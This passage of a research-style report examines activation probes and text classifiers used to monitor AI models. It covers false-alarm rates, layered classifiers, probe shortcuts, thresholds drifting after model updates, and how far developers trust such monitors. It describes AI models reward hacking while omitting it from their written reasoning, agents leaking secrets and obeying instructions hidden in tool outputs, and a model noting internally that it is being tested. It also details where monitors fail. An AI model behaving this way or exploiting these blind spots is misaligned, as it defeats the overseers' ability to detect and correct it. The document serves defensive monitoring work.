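This makes results from balanced tests easy to misread. In Raghav's test episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. About 2% of all the calls were leaks, and 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. If only one call in 10,000 were a leak, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give one real leak in about 670 alarms.

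### Adding a stronger second check

A probe that needs little compute can check every conversation and send only suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. In the same million conversations, a probe with a lenient threshold might detect 95% of real cases and flag 5% of harmless ones, sending on nine or ten real cases and 50,000 harmless ones. If the second classifier then detects 95% of those real cases and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises 9 true alarms and 50 false ones. The detection rate is still 90%, but false alarms fall from 1,000 to 50, and the slower classifier runs on only 5% of conversations.

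That calculation is probably too optimistic, because the harmless cases that the probe wrongly flags are likely to be hard for the second classifier too. If it flags 1% of these cases, it will raise 500 false alarms. The second classifier therefore helps most when its mistakes differ from the probe's.

Anthropic tested such a system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combined the two:

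$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table compares this with three earlier systems. All were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
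|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. The evidence for better protection is weaker, because the four rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities. If the last system had the same rate as the first, testers would be expected to find about four vulnerabilities in their 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Still, they found no attack that worked on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, after finding four on the first. The last system also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. Its rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals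 per million, and most of those are presumably false alarms if real attacks are rare.

Google DeepMind combines a probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to the language model. On its own, the rolling-window probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for Flash Lite, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as any of them. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a combination that was more accurate than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for the savings is much stronger than the evidence for the small gains in accuracy.

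### What happens after an alarm

An alarm can send a case to a reviewer, pause the model or stop it, and each response needs a different threshold. In Raghav's experiment, episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If a monitor flagged 5% of calls independently, 69% of these episodes would have at least one alarm. In practice, 59% did, because alarms tended to cluster in the same episodes. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm means a quick review of one call, but a monitor that stopped the agent at every alarm would stop most episodes in which the agent was behaving well.

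Raghav therefore also tried a stricter threshold, which raised an alarm in about one in 20 of those episodes but caught 26% of the episodes with a leak. Raghav set this threshold on the test episodes. A threshold set in the same way on the probe's training episodes raised alarms in 29% of the well-behaved test episodes, so a developer should set the threshold on fresh harmless episodes.

Requiring a text monitor to agree with the probe before stopping the agent didn't help. The best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10. Both detectors used the same input, and Raghav suggests sending alarms to a reviewer with different information, such as a person or a program that checks the drafted message before the agent sends it.

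TrajGuard's judge reads the text so far instead of the activations. If it finds the text safe, the program resets the risk score so that the same passage doesn't set off another alarm. On Vicuna-7B, the monitor increased the false alarm rate on harmless questions by 18.4 percentage points without the judge and by 1.0 point with it. The combined system delayed each answer by 190 milliseconds on average, compared with 750 when the judge alone checked the text every 40 tokens.

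The model under attack also served as the judge. When Liu and colleagues replaced it as judge with a safety classifier trained on similar attacks, the success rate of requests written in cipher fell from 14% to 6% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Are activations better than text?

The probe's advantage over a text monitor depends heavily on which text monitor is used. Raghav mainly used Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions about a transcript. At a similar rate of false alarms, Jev caught 26% of the leaking calls and the probe caught 82%. But only the probe had been trained on this task. A simple word-count classifier trained on the same labeled calls reached an AUROC of 0.96 in the test episodes, compared with 0.98 for the probe. Most of the probe's lead over Jev therefore came from training, although the probe still caught more leaks than the word-count classifier at the same rate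 of false alarms.

The secrets in this experiment were also fixed strings, so a filter that searched each message for those exact strings would have caught every leak. Activations might be more useful when an agent rewords or encodes a secret, but Raghav did not test this. In the TrajGuard comparison, Liu and colleagues gave the competing text filters only the prompt, so their results don't show whether activations are better than a text classifier that also reads the answer.

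Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with text classifiers trained on the same kind of data. The probe did almost as well as the text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The text classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than with the probe's, and averaging a probe with a text classifier worked better than averaging two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights in these averages on the test data, which favors the combinations, though equal weights did nearly as well. On this evidence, the best reasons to use activations are that probes need little computation and make different mistakes from text classifiers.

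### When written reasoning leaves something out

A monitor can also read a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* looked for reward hacking, or getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. A monitor that read o3-mini's reasoning could be far more effective than one that was given only its actions and outputs.

But training can make the reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward depended partly on the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2%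 to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, this share stayed about the same.

Suppose the run started with 100 hacks, and that the number of hacks grew in line with the signs in the solutions. About 89 of the 100 would have appeared in the model's reasoning at first, compared with about 80 of 126 by the end. A developer who counted only the hacks in the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement while the behavior got worse. The reasoning was still useful because it revealed almost two-thirds of the hacks, but the monitor's detection rate had dropped even though the monitor hadn't changed.

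Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to explain why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. This rule can be hard to follow. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Training can also change the reasoning indirectly. In the toy experiments of the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalizing models for admitting a certain form of cheating in their final answers also removed the admissions from their reasoning.

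A probe on a model's activations during its reasoning doesn't depend on the model mentioning its plan. Raghav tried one on gpt-oss-20b, scoring each call by its highest-scoring reasoning token. In the test episodes, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91, caught 14 of 26 leaking calls and flagged 2.4% of calls in episodes without a leak. In the development episodes, its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.60 for Jev, which was again untrained and read the same reasoning as text. Nothing in the experiment had pushed gpt-oss-20b to leave its plans out of its reasoning, so it is unknown whether a probe would have caught the unmentioned hacks in Google's run.

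## Checking whether the monitor can be relied on

A monitor that does well on its developer's test set may still fail in use, because real conversations differ from the test set and updates change the model it monitors. A useful test changes one thing that the monitor might wrongly depend on. The plan below has five such tests.

| What changes | Failure the test should expose | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
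| Topic and phrasing | The probe reads subject or style instead of the switch | Hold out whole datasets, reword the same requests, and add harmless prompts that look suspicious |
| Length of conversation | A short signal gets lost, or false alarms pile up | Put the same switch into short and long conversations, and count false alarms per conversation |
| Language | Scores shift from one language to another | Translate the same cases, have speakers check them, and report each language separately |
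| Staged or natural cases | The probe recognizes the staging | Use recorded incidents and reviewed samples of real traffic |
| Version of the model | The threshold no longer gives the intended false positive rate | Score stored harmless prompts again after every update |

In each test, the developer should keep the threshold that the monitor uses in practice and report the detection rate and the false positive rate, because AUROC alone can hide most of these failures. Each row needs its own test; Kramár and colleagues, for example, found that a probe could work on short prompts and miss nearly every attack in long ones.

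### Probes that learn a shortcut

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. If the harmful examples come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, the probe can tell them apart by topic, length or style. This shortcut also works on test examples from the same datasets, so an ordinary test won't reveal it.

The probes for malicious prompts in *False Sense of Security* (2025) were over 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new ones. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), such probes learn trigger words and typical patterns of instruction. Accuracy depends on a threshold, so some of the loss could come from all the scores shifting together. But AUROC, which needs no threshold, was also 8 to 16 points lower on datasets left out of training in a 2026 study by Fomin, cited in *Prompted to Discriminate*.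 Fomin found that SAE features that identified the dataset did not cause the gap, so this kind of shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

A change of wording can be enough to make a monitor miss a harmful request. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes that read the activation at the end of the prompt. The probes caught most plainly worded harmful requests but missed many of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. They did not fail in the same way on direct harmful requests from other benchmarks, so the templates seem to be responsible. A lower threshold would catch more of the requests inside templates, but the probes already raised false alarms on harmless prompts that touched on safety.

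Lie detectors may confuse lying with obedience or with playing a persona. Researchers usually get a model to lie by telling it to, so the lies in the training data are also cases of obedience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) names compliance, persona and the likelihood of the answer as possible confounders, and reports failures on role-play. When a model playing a flat-earther says something false, a probe that fires may be detecting the character rather than a lie. The paper proposes training on elementary facts with answers that conflict with the instructions, so that lying no longer coincides with obeying.

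Good results on new topics don't rule out a shortcut either. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize it. Changing only the topic can't show whether it did, so a stricter test would train on one format of deception and test on another.

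### Baselines that reveal a shortcut

The simplest baseline is a text classifier that counts words, trained on the same labels as the probe. Raghav's word counter came close to the probe's AUROC in predicting leaks. When that happens, vocabulary alone is enough to predict many of the labels, and the probe may have learned nothing beyond which words appear.

Cases that look like a switch but aren't make another good baseline. Suppose a monitor should raise an alarm when a model stops answering as an assistant and starts answering as a pirate. The developer should also test it on conversations in which the assistant translates a pirate's speech, edits a pirate story or quotes one. If the alarm sounds there too, the probe is detecting pirate talk rather than the switch. It is just as important to test the opposite case, because a model can switch without any of the usual signs in the text, as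 the probes for French showed when they missed the signal from the Latin trigger.

The developer should also check for duplicates between the training and test sets. In one dataset for predicting refusals, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set. A probe can do well on those requests by memorizing them.

Removing a known shortcut is harder than finding one. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested it on insider trading scenarios and on sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). When the probe used only 8 to 15 well-chosen principal components of the activations, it did nearly as well as a probe trained on the new data, so the training examples did contain a signal that carried over. But the search for these components used labels from the new data,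 and choosing components by the probe's own weights worked no better than using all of them. A developer who has only staged examples may not be able to tell which components to keep.

Changing what the model does with the text may help more. *Prompted to Discriminate* asks the model to classify the input before the probe reads its activations, which makes harmful and harmless inputs easier to separate across datasets. The gain remained when the instruction used meaningless labels such as A and B and no words about attacks, so it can't come from attack vocabulary in the instruction.

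### Probes that carried over, and natural cases

Some probes do work on unfamiliar data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained simple probes on synthetic text to recognize situations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. On varied real-world datasets, the probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models used as monitors. However, these situations are easier to detect than a switch in behavior. Whether a conversation concerns a medical emergency, for example, depends largely on its subject, so a probe may succeed by detecting the subject alone.

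Reward hacking is closer to the abrupt changes this report covers, since the model departs from its assigned task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behavior and that probes detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so a test by another group would be useful.

Natural cases for testing a monitor are scarce because serious misbehavior is rare and nobody labels it in advance. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests of its internal monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current internal traffic. The audits matter because recorded incidents are mostly ones that somebody already noticed, so a monitor could catch all of them and still miss a kind of behavior that nobody has noticed.

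Auditing a random sample would rarely find a miss. If a million conversations contain ten real switches and the monitor catches nine, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of the rest has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the one it missed. A better audit would mainly cover conversations that scored just below the threshold. It would also include a smaller random sample, because a switch that the probe can't detect at all may have a very low score.

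### How an update moves the threshold

A developer who sets the threshold on one version of a model may leave it in place when the next version arrives. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested this practice on 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to recognize harmful prompts and, on the older version of each model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer version.

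There were 18 comparisons because two of the updates were tested on two datasets. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B v0.1 changed from its base version to its chat version, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Across all 18 comparisons, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058.

The monitor can also start to miss more cases. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, the detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC again barely changed. This failure is more dangerous because people notice a sudden rise in false alarms but may mistake a drop in alarms for good news.

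The count of ten probably overstates the risk for a typical developer. Most of those updates turned a base model into a chat model, and few developers would keep the same monitor after that step. Eight of the 16 updates started from a model already tuned for chat, and two of these changed the false positive rate by a factor of two or more. One of the two also changed the default system prompt. Two in eight is still too many to ignore, and neither change was visible in AUROC.

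### Mean and spread

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update adds the same amount to every score, even though more harmless prompts are now above the fixed threshold. Stretching all the scores has a similar effect.

If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the false positive rate at threshold *T* is

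$$\text{FPR}=1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Take harmless scores with a mean of 0 and harmful ones with a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. The table shows what happens when an update changes all the scores and the threshold stays at 2.33.

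| Change to every score | False positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Add 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.3 | 3.7% | 89% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.3, then add 1 | 15.4% | 98% | 0.983 |
| Subtract 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

Real scores aren't exactly normal, so Shire and Kim kept their actual shape and only shifted and stretched them to match the new mean and standard deviation. For nine of the updates, they fixed their predictions about this model before seeing the results. The model reproduced the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. Many of those rates were easy to match because they had hardly changed. Among the 22 that had changed, the model succeeded in 17, compared with nine for a version that used only the shift in the mean. Predicting the false positive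 rate therefore requires both the mean and the standard deviation, and some updates change the scores in ways that neither describes.

Fine-tuning can cause the same problem. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on safety data, the false positive rate strayed from its target five to seven times as far, on a logarithmic scale, as after training on general instructions. The shortest runs, of only 25 steps, moved the rate most. The safety data seemed to push harmless prompts toward the harmful side of the probe. They did only one run per dataset and length, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the check is clearly needed even after a small update.

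### Checking with trusted harmless prompts

The check needs no new labels. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that set the threshold, runs them through the updated model and computes the mean and standard deviation of their new scores. The formula above then gives an estimated false positive rate for each version. Shire and Kim raise a warning if the rate has at least doubled or at least halved. In the example with both changes, the ratio is about 15, well above the 2 needed for a warning.

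Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this check caught 92% of the damaging changes and passed 90% of the others. A check based on a fall in AUROC caught 2% of the damaging changes. Counting how many stored prompts exceed the threshold worked about as well as the estimate, catching 94% of the damaging changes and passing 89% of the others. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught 97%, but also flagged almost half of the harmless changes.

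If the false positive rate has moved, the developer can use the same stored prompts to set a new threshold. Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 prompts in nine comparisons, and each time the average false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. But a new threshold doesn't always restore detection. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after it with the new threshold.

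The stored prompts must resemble the traffic on which the developer wants a 1% rate, and must include no harmful prompts. A 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts lies near the tenth-highest score. If ten harmful prompts with very high scores get into the set, they fill the top ten places and push the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim tested such a mixture, the monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

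A developer should also keep a private set of labeled harmful prompts for each kind of harm, because harmless prompts can't reveal that the monitor has stopped detecting one kind. Optimizing against a monitor can defeat it, and passing the tests described here doesn't show that a monitor would withstand such optimization.

Other repairs need the same check afterward. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning often made probes worse at ranking cases, while quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, mostly did not. The signal was usually still in the activations but no longer lined up with the probe. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones could repair the ranking without labels. But neither of the two such mappings Shire and Kim tried reliably brought the false positive rate back to its target.

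Switching languages can shift the probe's scores in a similar way, as happened on the Assistant Axis. Running trusted harmless prompts in each language would reveal the shift, but changing the threshold won't help if the probe can't separate the cases it is meant to distinguish.

### From a score to a useful alarm

Even when the model is stable, an AI agent's monitor can rank cases well and still be of little use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited monitors in four settings: recognizing high-stakes inputs, and predicting whether a model would refuse, whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, and whether an agent would fail a task in a web application. Gao used separate data to set thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%. The table gives results for monitors that combined activations with the visible text.

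| Setting | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit | Actual false alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Hidden instructions | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| Web tasks | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | – |

Another monitor for hidden instructions, which averaged activations over the whole request, failed most strikingly. Its AUROC was 0.92 for single attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions. Each case was a task that the agent tried ten times, and the highest score in a case decided whether the monitor raised an alarm. False alarms add up over repeated attempts, as they did over the calls in Raghav's episodes, so a developer has to set the threshold for the unit a reviewer will handle, such as a whole task.

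To judge whether a warning comes in time, we need to know when the monitor reads the activations. Gao's monitor for hidden instructions read them after the agent had received the malicious text and before its next action, so an alarm could still have prevented harm. The refusal monitor read them before the first word of the answer. Recognizing a high-stakes input doesn't predict what the model will do, so a developer shouldn't describe it as early warning of a switch in behavior.

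The meaning of a probe's score depends on what it is compared with. Activations are computed from the input, so they can't contain information that would be unavailable to someone who read the same input perfectly. A probe can only make that information easier to use. Gao therefore compared each probe with a text monitor that had the same input at the same moment. Adding activations to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% for high-stakes inputs and from 61% to 72% for refusals. For hidden instructions, the text monitor caught two of the 38 cases and the combined monitor caught one. The high AUROC for hidden instructions is not evidence that the probe had found a hidden intention.

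The monitors for hidden instructions also failed to carry over from one set of tasks to another. Thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% with activations alone and 20.0% with both sources. The lower figure is 14 false alarms in 75 harmless cases, which would happen less than 0.2% of the time if the two sets of tasks were alike. At the 5% limit, all the correct alarms came from tasks in one application, Slack, so an overall detection rate would have been misleading about protection in other applications. These results are a reason for caution about this monitor, but they don't establish how often monitors fail in general, because the test covered one model and one type of attack and had two fewer positive cases than Gao had required in advance.

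In the web tasks, there was too little data to set any threshold. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. If 5% of all harmless cases really score above some level, the chance that none of the *m* cases does is 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>. To have 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most *α*, the developer needs

$$m\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

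which is 59 cases for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit. Gao had 23, so the monitor raised no alarms at all, and its false positive rate of zero meant nothing. The same formula gives about 3,000 cases for a limit of 0.1%. For the limit of nine in a million that would make half the alarms real in the earlier example, it gives about 333,000. Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as independent cases.

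The monitor with the highest AUROC may not be the best one at low false positive rates. When Gao trained a refusal monitor specifically for low false positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% false positive limit, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%, so the method doesn't always help.

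### How far Anthropic trusts its monitors

Developers have a growing reason to want monitors that read activations. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that newer models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

One of Anthropic's approaches translates activations into ordinary language, so researchers don't have to name the unwanted behavior in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, these descriptions suggested that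 the model sometimes represented that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output, and the researchers used other methods to corroborate these cases.

The training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation. It doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent one can still be wrong. The descriptions need the same tests as a probe, including tests on harmless cases that might produce an alarming description.

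In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. OpenAI likewise uses activation probes as only the first layer of its internal monitoring. A model then reviews cases, followed by automated investigations and human responders.
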